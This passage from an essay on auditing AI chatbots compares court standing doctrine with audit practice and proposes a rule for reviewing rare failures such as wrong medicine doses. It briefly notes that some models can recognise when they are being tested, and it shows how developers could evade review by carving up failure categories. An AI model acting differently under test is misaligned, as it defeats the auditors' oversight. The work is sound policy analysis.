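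The state laws may be the wrong place for a trend duty. In its findings for California's act, the legislature lists avoiding burdens on smaller companies behind the frontier among its aims. The act's computing threshold is a reasonable way to identify models that might help someone build a weapon, but a poor way to identify chatbots that give bad advice about tablets, because a less capable model with 50 million users can do more of this kind of harm than a frontier model with 50,000. A trend duty should depend on how many people use a system and what they use it for.

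Officials in New York and Illinois could still propose one, since their annual reports must include any changes they recommend to the law. California's act requires a yearly review of only the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", not the definition of a critical safety incident.

A narrow reporting duty seems easier to justify than a general one. It could cover widely used systems and a short list of harms, such as wrong advice about medicines, and require quarterly counts along with the number of relevant conversations. Developers could report a sharp increase sooner, as under Article 88. They should still have to report a steady rate, because a chatbot may have been giving the wrong time to take thyroid tablets since its first release.

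## Where the comparison with lawsuits fails: standing, parties and remedies

A reporting law can require a developer to submit its failure counts even if no one has complained. A federal court can act only after someone with standing sues. The capable-of-repetition exception does not relax this requirement. It can let a court continue hearing a case after the dispute has ended, but only if the dispute was live when the suit began, and most AI failures are over before anyone thinks of complaining.

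### A dispute that ended before the lawsuit

A 1986 federal law requires companies that use certain toxic chemicals to file yearly reports on them, partly so that people living nearby know about the danger. A small steel company in Chicago filed no reports starting in 1988. In 1995 an environmental group, Citizens for a Better Environment, gave the company the warning that the law requires before a private lawsuit, and the company promptly filed all the overdue reports. The Environmental Protection Agency chose not to act, and the group sued after waiting the required 60 days.

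In *Steel Co. v. Citizens for a Better Environment* (1998), the Supreme Court held that the group lacked standing because nothing it asked for would make up for the late forms. Any penalties would go to the Treasury. Justice Antonin Scalia called a declaration that the company had broken the law "seemingly worthless to all the world" because nobody disputed the violation. Access to the company's records could only deter future violations, and the group had not alleged that any were coming. Justice John Paul Stevens, who would have dismissed the suit for a different reason, objected that punishing a wrongdoer can also redress an injury. He pointed out that private citizens in England and early America regularly prosecuted criminals without receiving any money.

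The government had argued that when a defendant stops its conduct because someone threatens to sue, courts should presume that it will start again. Scalia replied that this "makes a sword out of a shield", because a plaintiff can use the presumption to keep an existing lawsuit alive but not to show the injury needed to begin one. In *Laidlaw*, the U.S. Supreme Court quoted this passage and applied the same limit to the capable-of-repetition exception, writing that "Standing admits of no similar exception". A patient who sues over her confinement in a segregated institution can continue her case after moving to a community programme, but she could not have started it then.

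The Galveston terminal company sued well before the Commission's order expired, but the mother who asked about the painkiller would have had to sue during a conversation that lasted a few minutes. If the overdose had injured her child, she might have been able to seek damages afterwards, but the exception would not have helped her get a court order to fix the chatbot.

An auditor can drop the condition that the dispute was live at the start. Ginsburg explained in *Laidlaw* that standing reserves the courts' scarce resources for people with a concrete stake. Auditors also have scarce resources, but they can allocate them by the harm they expect to prevent, which does not depend on when someone complained.

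### The man the police choked

On 6 October 1976, two Los Angeles police officers stopped Adolph Lyons for a burned-out tail light and met him with drawn revolvers. He offered no resistance, but one of them choked him until he blacked out, damaging his larynx. They then gave him a traffic ticket and let him go. Lyons sued for damages and for an order barring the police from using chokeholds on people who did not threaten deadly force.

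In *Los Angeles v. Lyons* (1983), the Supreme Court held, five to four, that Lyons lacked standing to seek an injunction against police chokeholds. Justice Byron White wrote that Lyons would have had to show that he would meet the police again, and that either every officer always choked everyone or the city had ordered or authorised officers to do so. White accepted that officers would sometimes use the holds illegally in the "countless encounters" between police and citizens, but he considered it only speculation that Lyons would be the victim.

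According to Justice Thurgood Marshall's dissent, officers across the city had used chokeholds at least 975 times between February 1975 and July 1980, about 15 times a month, and 16 people had died after being put in one since 1975. Marshall objected that if nobody could prove they would be the next victim, nobody could challenge the policy, and the city could continue it for as long as it was willing to pay damages.

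Lyons also relied on the capable-of-repetition exception. White rejected this partly because Lyons could not show that the police would choke him again, and partly because his damages claim was pending, so a court could still decide whether the officers had acted legally. The second reason matters for auditors too, because an audit may add little if a court or regulator is already examining the same AI failure.

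Judges still rely on *Lyons*. *Lyons, Remedies, and the Fourth Amendment in Noem v. Vasquez Perdomo* (Brett, 2026) discusses an order that barred immigration officers around Los Angeles from detaining people without reasonable suspicion. The Supreme Court suspended the order without giving reasons, but Justice Brett Kavanaugh said he thought the plaintiffs lacked standing under *Lyons*.

White wrote that local authorities should take complaints like Lyons's seriously and that state courts were free to apply looser rules. He objected to a federal court handling such complaints, which leaves room for an auditor to do so.

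### A false match with a terrorist

*TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* is the closest case to a recurring AI failure, although the software was very simple. TransUnion, one of the three big US credit agencies, sold businesses an extra check of customers' names against a Treasury list of terrorists, drug traffickers and other serious criminals. The check compared only first and last names, so it flagged thousands of law-abiding people who shared a name with someone on the list. In February 2011, Sergio Ramirez tried to buy a car in Dublin, California. The salesman refused to sell it to him, saying he was on a "terrorist list", and his wife had to buy it in her name.

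Ramirez sued on behalf of 8,185 people to whom TransUnion had sent similar letters about a possible match over about seven months. A jury awarded them more than $60 million, which an appeals court cut to about $40 million. The Supreme Court then held, five to four, that only the 1,853 whose reports TransUnion had sent to potential creditors in those seven months had standing to claim that the company had been careless about accuracy.

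Kavanaugh compared the alerts on the other 6,332 people to a defamatory letter that its author keeps in a desk drawer. He accepted that a risk of future harm can sometimes justify an order to prevent it, but held that these people could not claim damages for a risk that had not materialised. They had not shown that they knew about the alerts, and he wrote that if they won, many would first learn of their "injury" when they received a cheque for it.

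Justice Clarence Thomas, joined by Justices Breyer, Sotomayor and Kagan, argued in dissent that Congress had given each consumer a personal right to careful handling of their own credit file, and that a consumer could sue whenever that right was violated. The majority replied that Congress could then call clean air an individual right and let every American claim $100 from any business that polluted anywhere. Kagan wrote separately that the Court was "for the first time" barring people whom Congress had allowed to sue, according to Bloomberg Law's *Supreme Court Limits Consumer Suits in Win for TransUnion*.

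Thomas also described an earlier case, in which TransUnion had flagged Sandra Cortez, born in 1944, as a match for a woman born in 1971. Cortez sued in 2005 and won, and the jury added a handwritten note urging the company to overhaul its practices completely. TransUnion began to require an exact match of names and to call the result a "potential match", but it still did not compare dates of birth. Ramirez visited the car dealer about six years after Cortez sued.

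An auditor would have counted all 8,185 alerts, because the same crude comparison produced every one. Whether TransUnion had sent a report to a creditor depended mostly on whether the person had applied for credit. The true number of false alerts was probably higher, since the class included only people who had received a letter in those seven months. The Court's distinction is still useful because it separates the number of errors from the number of people they harmed. The mother who asked the chatbot again and got the right dose belongs with the 6,332 whose reports were not sent, because the error did not harm her, though it could harm a parent who asks only once.

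Courts and auditors also need different kinds of proof. The plaintiffs sought damages for a 46-month period, but the record covered only seven of those months, in which TransUnion sent out reports on 23% of the class. They argued that it had probably sent out many more in the other 39 months. Kavanaugh called this "a serious argument" but found the inference too weak. If class members had the same independent chance of having a report sent out in every seven-month period, TransUnion would have sent out reports on about 81% of them, or roughly 6,700 people, over the 46 months. The real figure was probably lower, because some people apply for credit often and others rarely do. A court cannot use such a rough estimate to decide who should receive damages, but it would be ample reason for an auditor to investigate.

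### Who complains, and about whom

In *TransUnion*, the false alert was the conduct in dispute, not a party to the case. A chatbot's answer is in the same position, so someone must complain about it, and some person or company must account for it.

The person an output harms may never see it. The car salesman saw the alert before Ramirez did, and when Ramirez asked for his credit file, TransUnion left the alert out of the copy it sent him. If an employer uses software to rank job applicants, the employer sees the ranking, but a rejected applicant may see only a rejection letter. A complaint system open only to the software's users would rely on employers and car dealers, who have little reason to object. The system should also accept reports from the people the software evaluates, though many of them will not know that software was involved.

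It may also be unclear who should answer the complaint. The Commission alone issued the order against the Galveston terminal. A wrong dose from a pharmacy's chatbot could come from the model, the pharmacy's instructions to it, an outdated medicines database or a question that left out the child's weight. A plaintiff has to connect the injury to a particular defendant, whereas an auditor can start investigating before knowing who is responsible. Suppose the chatbot gives a dangerous dose once in 1,000 answers with the pharmacy's instructions and once in 100,000 without them. The instructions are then the main problem, even though the complaint may have gone to the model's developer.

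An auditor who does not have to wait for a complaint avoids much of this difficulty. Government agencies have long worked in this way.

### Investigating on suspicion

In the early 1940s a federal appeals court upheld, with changes, a Federal Trade Commission order requiring Morton Salt, International Salt and 18 other producers to stop certain pricing practices. The companies reported that they had complied. About four years later, in September 1947, the Commission demanded much more detailed reports, including the companies' prices and terms of sale since January 1944. Morton and International refused, arguing that the Commission had not accused them of any new violation and was on a "fishing expedition".

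In *United States v. Morton Salt Co.* (1950), salt companies argued that the Federal Trade Commission was on a fishing expedition when it demanded reports on how they were complying with a cease-and-desist order. Justice Robert Jackson, writing for the Supreme Court, assumed that it was and ruled for the Commission anyway. He acknowledged that the Commission had no evidence against the companies and had at most "a suspicion, or let us say a curiosity" about whether their reform had lasted. A court could not look for evidence on that basis, because its power extends only to cases and controversies. Jackson thought an agency was more like a grand jury, which can investigate "merely on suspicion" that someone is breaking the law, or simply to make sure that nobody is. The Commission was in much the same position as an auditor who hears from a developer that a chatbot no longer gives dangerous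 doses.

Perhaps the most damaging objection to the whole comparison is that Article III does not bind auditors, so they need no exception to it. An auditor who wants to study last year's overdoses can go ahead. The best reply is that auditors cannot investigate everything, and the exception can help them choose their cases.

Jackson's decision also depended on a statute. Congress had authorised the Commission to demand reports and had set a penalty of $100 a day for companies that failed to file them. Many AI auditors have no such power. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, distinguish a company's internal auditors from the external auditors it hires and from third parties, such as regulators, journalists and non-profits. They argue that all auditors should have at least black-box access, which lets them ask a system any questions they choose and see its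 answers, but not how it works. Black-box access protects trade secrets and lets an auditor use the same test on different systems.

Even black-box access can be expensive when failures are rare. Ruling out a failure rate of one in a million takes three million answers without a failure, which would cost $30,000 at one cent each. Separate tests for 1,000 kinds of failure would cost $30 million. A large developer could probably afford this, but few journalists or non-profits could. Black-box access also does not let an auditor search old conversations or test a model that the developer has withdrawn.

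Cen and Alur's *AI Auditing and the Access Question*, an earlier version of the argument, made the bolder claim that the results of black-box audits are "guaranteed to be faithful" to how an AI system behaves in practice, whereas people can behave differently when someone audits them. That guarantee no longer holds, because models such as GPT-5.2 can often recognise when they are being tested.

The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large online platforms to undergo independent audits every year and gives some researchers special access to data and systems, as Cen and Alur explain. By contrast, California's privacy act requires some businesses to assess the risks of processing personal information, but protects them from having to divulge trade secrets in doing so.

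### No opponent, no precedent and often no remedy

Federal courts require a personal stake partly because two sides with something to lose will test each other's arguments. An audit usually has no second side. The auditor chooses the question, designs the test and writes the conclusion, and the only people who know enough to find the mistakes may work for the developer. If the developer also pays the auditor, neither may be eager to look for bad news. Letting the developer reply before publication and paying someone else to argue the users' case would help. Auditors in other fields also check one another, and a public board oversees the firms that audit US companies' accounts.

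Cen and Alur suggest that a statistical test can serve some of the functions of legal procedure. Like a legal presumption, the test's starting hypothesis stands until the evidence refutes it, and the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to refute it. For rare failures, the choice of hypothesis can decide the result. Suppose the limit is one dangerous dose in 100,000 answers, and a chatbot gives 1,000 answers without an error. The chatbot passes if the auditor presumes that it meets the limit, because nothing contradicts the presumption, but it fails under the opposite presumption, which would take about 300,000 clean answers to refute. For a potentially fatal error, the burden should probably fall on the developer, which can run the tests more cheaply than anyone else.

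Audits also create no binding precedent. When the Supreme Court decided *Morton Salt*, lower federal courts had to follow its reasoning in later cases. A finding about one model version does not oblige anyone to act on the next, and may not be true of it, as ChatGPT's changing rate of hateful content showed. A measured rate therefore goes out of date quickly. But auditors can reuse the definition of the failure, the questions that provoked it and the method of grading the answers, so a second audit of the same failure should take much less work than the first.

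A court can order a defendant to change its conduct or pay damages, but an outside auditor can often only publish its findings. The auditor also may not know what change to recommend. Cen and Alur cite an argument by Casper and colleagues that black-box audits cannot suggest remedies when a model fails, because the model's answers alone may not show what went wrong inside it.

However, a company or city may keep a practice after losing in court, or change one without a court order in force. TransUnion went on matching people by name alone after Cortez won her case against it. Lyons lost his case, and the order he had won in the lower courts never took effect because higher courts kept suspending it. But by the time he lost, the Los Angeles police chief had banned one of the two chokeholds and the police board had temporarily restricted the other. According to the Supreme Court, the board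 acted after a "spirited, vigorous, and at times emotional debate" in the city that spring. Two cases prove little, but they suggest that a published finding can matter even when nobody has the power to enforce it.

### Reasons for an auditor to hold back

Courts limit the cases they hear for reasons besides workload. Kavanaugh argued in *TransUnion* that the executive branch should decide how aggressively to enforce the law, because private plaintiffs and their lawyers are not accountable to the public. Federal judges are also unelected, and they can strike down laws passed by elected politicians. People may accept that power more readily if judges use it only when a real dispute requires it. An auditor's report can't strike down a law, so auditors have less need for this restraint.

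Auditors still need some restraint. Jackson acknowledged in *Morton Salt* that agencies that both investigate and prosecute can be "harsh and overzealous". The Supreme Court therefore required an agency to have authority for its inquiry, avoid making demands that are too indefinite and seek only reasonably relevant information. Auditors could sensibly adopt the same limits. If they publish alarming reports about trivial mistakes, developers and the public will stop reading them. If they investigate only unpopular companies, their findings will look political even when they are correct.

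Users' privacy is a stronger reason for restraint. The Commission wanted to know what companies charged for salt, whereas an auditor looking for dangerous doses may want to read what people have told a chatbot about their children's illnesses, and those people are not suspected of anything. The intrusion also grows as the failure becomes rarer. At a rate of one in 100,000, an auditor would have to search about a million conversations to find ten dangerous doses. Cen and Alur note that European data protection law allows regulators to handle personal data only where necessary and proportionate. Only a serious harm, such as a possibly fatal overdose, could justify a search on that scale.

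An auditor can reduce the intrusion by starting with invented questions, which expose nobody, and then turning to conversations that users have submitted with a complaint or agreed to share. If these are not enough, the developer can run the search and pass on only the results. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 is about children's medicines and all the overdoses occur there. Software could pick out those 1,000 conversations from the million and check each dose against a table. If it caught all ten overdoses and wrongly flagged 1% of the good answers, a pharmacist would have to read only about 20 conversations, with the names removed.

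The software would still have scanned all one million conversations, and some users will object to that even if no person reads what they wrote. Before asking for such a search, an auditor should have to explain why invented questions and volunteered conversations were not enough.

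## An audit rule built from what survives, applied to one example

One bad answer may justify a search through a million private conversations, or no search at all, and an auditor needs a way to decide which. The rule proposed here borrows from the courts, but no court, regulator or auditing body has adopted it. It covers failures that people have seen only once or a few times, and tells an auditor to open a review when the first three of these conditions hold:

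1. The failure, or the chance to study it, would probably disappear before an ordinary investigation finished.
2. The auditor expects the failure to recur across all users, and can state a rate and how uncertain it is.
3. The known events share a cause or pattern that the auditor can describe.
4. Once the review is open, a later change to the model does not close it unless the developer shows that the failure is gone.

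| Part of the rule | Legal idea it keeps | What it drops |
|---|---|---|
| Short life | A dispute can end too soon for anyone to decide it | The years that litigation takes as the yardstick; the need for a live dispute at the start |
| Recurrence | A reasonable expectation of repetition, for anyone, as in the states' public-interest exception | The same-party requirement |
| Shared pattern | The "materially similar" events of *FEC v. Wisconsin Right to Life* | Class certification; proof of an official policy, as in *Lyons* |
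| Proof of repair | The burden that voluntary cessation puts on the defendant | The "absolutely clear" standard, which a stated failure rate replaces |

The rule favours short-lived failures because they leave less time to wait for evidence, even though a failure that lasts for years can harm more people. If a failure will still be there next year, the auditor can usually let complaints accumulate, but if the model will be gone in a month, the auditor has to start with whatever evidence there is.

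### Ninety days with a faulty model

The chatbot in the earlier example gives 100 dangerous doses a day in 10 million conversations. Suppose users report 1% of those doses, so the auditor receives about one complaint a day, and the developer replaces the model version after 90 days.

If Spanish speakers, who make up 10% of users, again send 40% of the complaints, the betting-style test of Dai, Gradu and colleagues would flag them after about 59 complaints, near day 59. By then the chatbot would have given 5,900 of the 9,000 dangerous doses it will give before the developer withdraws it about a month later.

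The figure of 59 is an average. Complaints arrive at random, so about one time in six the version would leave service before the test flagged anything.

Nearly all the delay comes from waiting for complaints. Confirming the problem should take no more than a month, because the auditor knows from the flag where to look. If all the errors occur in the one conversation in 1,000 that concerns children's medicines, about one in 25 Spanish answers on that subject is dangerous. An auditor who asked 75 such questions in Spanish would have a 95% chance of seeing at least one dangerous dose.

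That makes the result fragile. If users report only 0.1% of the errors, the auditor gets one complaint every ten days, or nine during the version's life. The flag would come near day 590, when the developer would be on its seventh version. If users report 1% but the version lasts only 30 days, the auditor gets about 30 complaints, half what the test needs. With both changes, the auditor would get about three.

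The developer has some control over both numbers. Moving the complaint button somewhere less obvious could lower the reporting rate as much as any change in users' behaviour.

The auditor does not have to restart the count with each new version. Dai, Gradu and colleagues note that their test can work without assuming that all reports come from one unchanging distribution. In the Spanish example, the limit on false flags would hold across several versions as long as Spanish speakers' expected share of complaints stayed at or below 20% in each. A flag would then mean that at least one version had a disparity, though it might not be the current one. Counting across versions helps only if the failure persists through the updates, and it does not protect people who receive dangerous doses in the meantime.

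### Starting from one complaint

An auditor who can question the system directly can work much faster. In this example, one in 100 answers about children's medicines is dangerous across all languages. After the first complaint, the auditor could ask 300 realistic questions on the subject and have a 95% chance of seeing the failure again. The review could begin in the first week, after a few hundred dangerous doses instead of 5,900.

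This depends on guessing correctly that the errors are concentrated in questions about medicines. If they were spread evenly over all conversations, the auditor would need about 300,000 questions. The model must also behave in the test as it does with parents.

Dai and colleagues caution that one person's bad experience does not necessarily mean the system has a problem. That is a good reason to run the 300 questions before opening a full review, but not to wait for more complaints when the harm could be fatal.

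In the autumn of 1974, an airline crew approaching Dulles Airport in Virginia misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and narrowly missed a mountaintop. The airline told its own pilots, but no system existed for warning pilots at other airlines. Six weeks later, on 1 December, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood a clearance in the same way on the same approach, descended too early and hit the mountain, killing everyone on board. The crash led to the creation of NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which began work in April 1976, according to the system's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026).

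The near miss would have satisfied two of the rule's conditions, because the pattern was clear and other crews would keep flying the approach. But the danger was not short-lived, so an auditor who applied the rule strictly might have waited for more reports. The rule should therefore treat short duration as a reason to open a review, but not as a requirement when the next failure could kill someone.

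Most near misses are not followed by a crash, so this case looks easier in hindsight than it was at the time. The reporting system received 8,846 reports in February 2026 and issued 36 alerts that month, about one for every 246 reports. Its analysts screen every report, but they leave corrective action to the organisations they alert, which have the authority to fix the problem. An AI auditor could take a similarly small step after one serious complaint by warning the developer and asking it to keep a working copy of the system while the auditor decides whether to go further.

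### How many false alarms to accept

If the auditor watched 1,000 patterns (50 kinds of failure in each of 20 languages) and kept the overall chance of a false flag at 5%, the flag would come on day 98 instead of day 59, eight days after the model version had left service.

The auditor can flag a pattern earlier by accepting some false alarms. The table assumes 1,000 patterns and one complaint a day about dangerous doses.

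| Highest chance of wrongly flagging each pattern | Most false alarms to expect, on average | Day of the flag |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005% | 0.05 | 98 |
| 1% | 10 | 45 |
| 5% | 50 | 30 |

If an investigator needs three working days to dismiss a false alarm, ten would take six weeks and fifty would take 150 working days, most of one person's year. In exchange, the auditor would catch the dangerous doses 15 days sooner, before the chatbot gave another 1,500 of them. That seems worth it for an error that could kill a child but not for a harmless one, so the limit should vary with the severity of the error.

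A stricter limit removes only the alarms that arise by chance, and not those from a group that simply complains more readily.

### How drug regulators choose

Drug regulators have long had to make this choice, and they accept that a great many of their investigations will find nothing. The European Medicines Agency looks for "signals", meaning information that suggests a medicine may have an unknown effect or that a known effect has changed. Under its *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module IX* (2017), staff who check a signal consider whether the medicine's leaflet already covers the reaction, how strong the evidence is and how serious the reaction would be. They also look at the number of cases relative to the number of patients, and at whether the cases resemble one another, for example in how soon the reaction began. These checks are close to the rule's conditions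 on recurrence and shared pattern.

The European Medicines Agency's *2025 Annual Report on EudraVigilance* (2026) shows how few signals get through. EudraVigilance, the EU's database of suspected side effects, took in 1,765,581 reports in 2025, including follow-ups. The agency's own staff reviewed 1,201 potential signals that year, about two-thirds of them from screening the database. Their outcomes were:

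| Outcome | Potential signals | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Closed | 894 | 74.4% |
| Still under review | 175 | 14.6% |
| Monitored | 99 | 8.2% |
| Sent to the safety committee | 33 | 2.7% |

The staff therefore closed 27 signals for each one they sent to the committee. Some of the closed signals were probably real effects that the leaflet already mentioned, rather than false alarms. The committee also received 27 signals from national authorities, which brought its total to 60. By the end of the year, 26 of the 60 had led to new product information.

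The committee reviewed less serious reactions as well as the gravest ones. Its list for 2025 included hospital admissions among elderly people who had received a chikungunya vaccine, and eyelash growth in patients taking the cancer drug afatinib. The eyelash growth led to a change in the product information, but a system that selected reactions purely by severity would have missed it.

An AI auditor could copy these checks but not the timetable. After the agency validates a signal, the responsible official has up to 30 days to decide whether the committee should consider it. In the 90-day example, that step alone would take nearly all the time left after the flag. A medicine usually stays the same for years, so regulators can still study it after a month's delay.

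An EU pilot gives little reason to expect that a first round of screening by developers would replace an auditor's. From February 2018 to December 2025, drug companies in the pilot monitored EudraVigilance for selected substances. They sent regulators 61 signal notifications, of which 13 were valid and one reached the committee. The companies could also report signals through other procedures, so this count may leave out their best ones.

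### Severity, frequency and warning signs

Suppose a different error is nearly always fatal but occurs only once in 10 million conversations. It would happen 90 times before the developer replaced the model. If 1% of cases were reported, there would be a 40% chance of no complaints, and a test that needs dozens of them would miss the error. Frequency alone and the number of complaints are therefore both bad guides to what to investigate.

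The US office that investigates vehicle defects weighs frequency and severity together. NHTSA's *Risk-Based Processes for Safety Defect Analysis and Management of Recalls* (2020) includes a sample grid with five levels of frequency, coloured from green to red as the risk rises. It also considers whether a driver would notice the problem in time:

- If a defect can kill or severely injure and gives little or no warning, it is yellow at the lowest frequency and red at all the others.
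- If the same defect gives good warning, it is green at the two lowest frequencies, yellow at the next and red only at the top two.
- If a defect can cause only minor injuries, it is green at every frequency except the highest, where it is yellow.

Poor warning thus counts for as much as two levels of frequency. This weighting suits AI well, because a parent will probably notice an answer that recommends 40 bottles of syrup but may not notice one with a misplaced decimal point. The less noticeable error is more dangerous and draws fewer complaints, so an auditor who ranked failures by complaints would place it too low.

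NHTSA also opens few formal investigations. NHTSA's *Office of Defects Investigation Quarterly Metrics* records 76,304 complaints and 38 new investigations in the year to March 2026, or one investigation for about every 2,000 complaints. The figures for 2019 were almost the same, at 75,267 and 37. But manufacturers began 1,008 recalls in the year to March 2026, and NHTSA's 2020 account explains that they often do so after informal discussions, without a formal investigation. An AI auditor might likewise settle many cases by showing the developer the evidence.

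The office's earlier record shows how a sensible method can fail in practice. In 2013, its staff proposed 56 investigations of defects in cars and other light vehicles. The office did not pursue 32 of them, and it had no documented reason for 18 of those, according to Automotive Fleet. National Law Review reports that the staff who interpreted statistical tests of manufacturers' data had no training in statistics. An auditor should record why it declined each case, because the next complaint may supply the missing evidence. The European guideline similarly treats a rejected signal as one that lacks enough evidence "at that point in time".

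### Who draws the boundaries of a pattern

A developer that wants to avoid reviews has a reason to define failures narrowly. Suppose it divides the complaints about dangerous doses evenly among ten medicines. Each medicine would then receive one complaint every ten days. The test would take about 590 days to flag the Spanish complaints about any of them, and longer if the auditor raised the threshold to allow for the extra patterns.

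A very broad definition can hide the problem just as well. Suppose broadening the category to "wrong medical figures" adds nine other complaints a day, and Spanish speakers send 10% of those. Their share of the whole category would be 13%, well below the test's 20% threshold, so the test would almost certainly never flag them.

An auditor determined to investigate a company has the opposite temptation, to choose a category so broad that something in it is sure to recur and then cite the recurrence as the reason for a review.

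NHTSA's sample grid groups incidents that involve the same or a similar part, type of failure and conditions leading to it. For a chatbot, an auditor could group complaints by the task, the type of error and the circumstances, and write the definition down before counting. The auditor can also test more than one definition. Using a narrow, a medium and a broad version in each of 20 languages would make 60 patterns instead of 20. If the medium version is the right one, the test would flag the Spanish complaints after about 70 reports instead of 59, an 11-day delay in the 90-day example.
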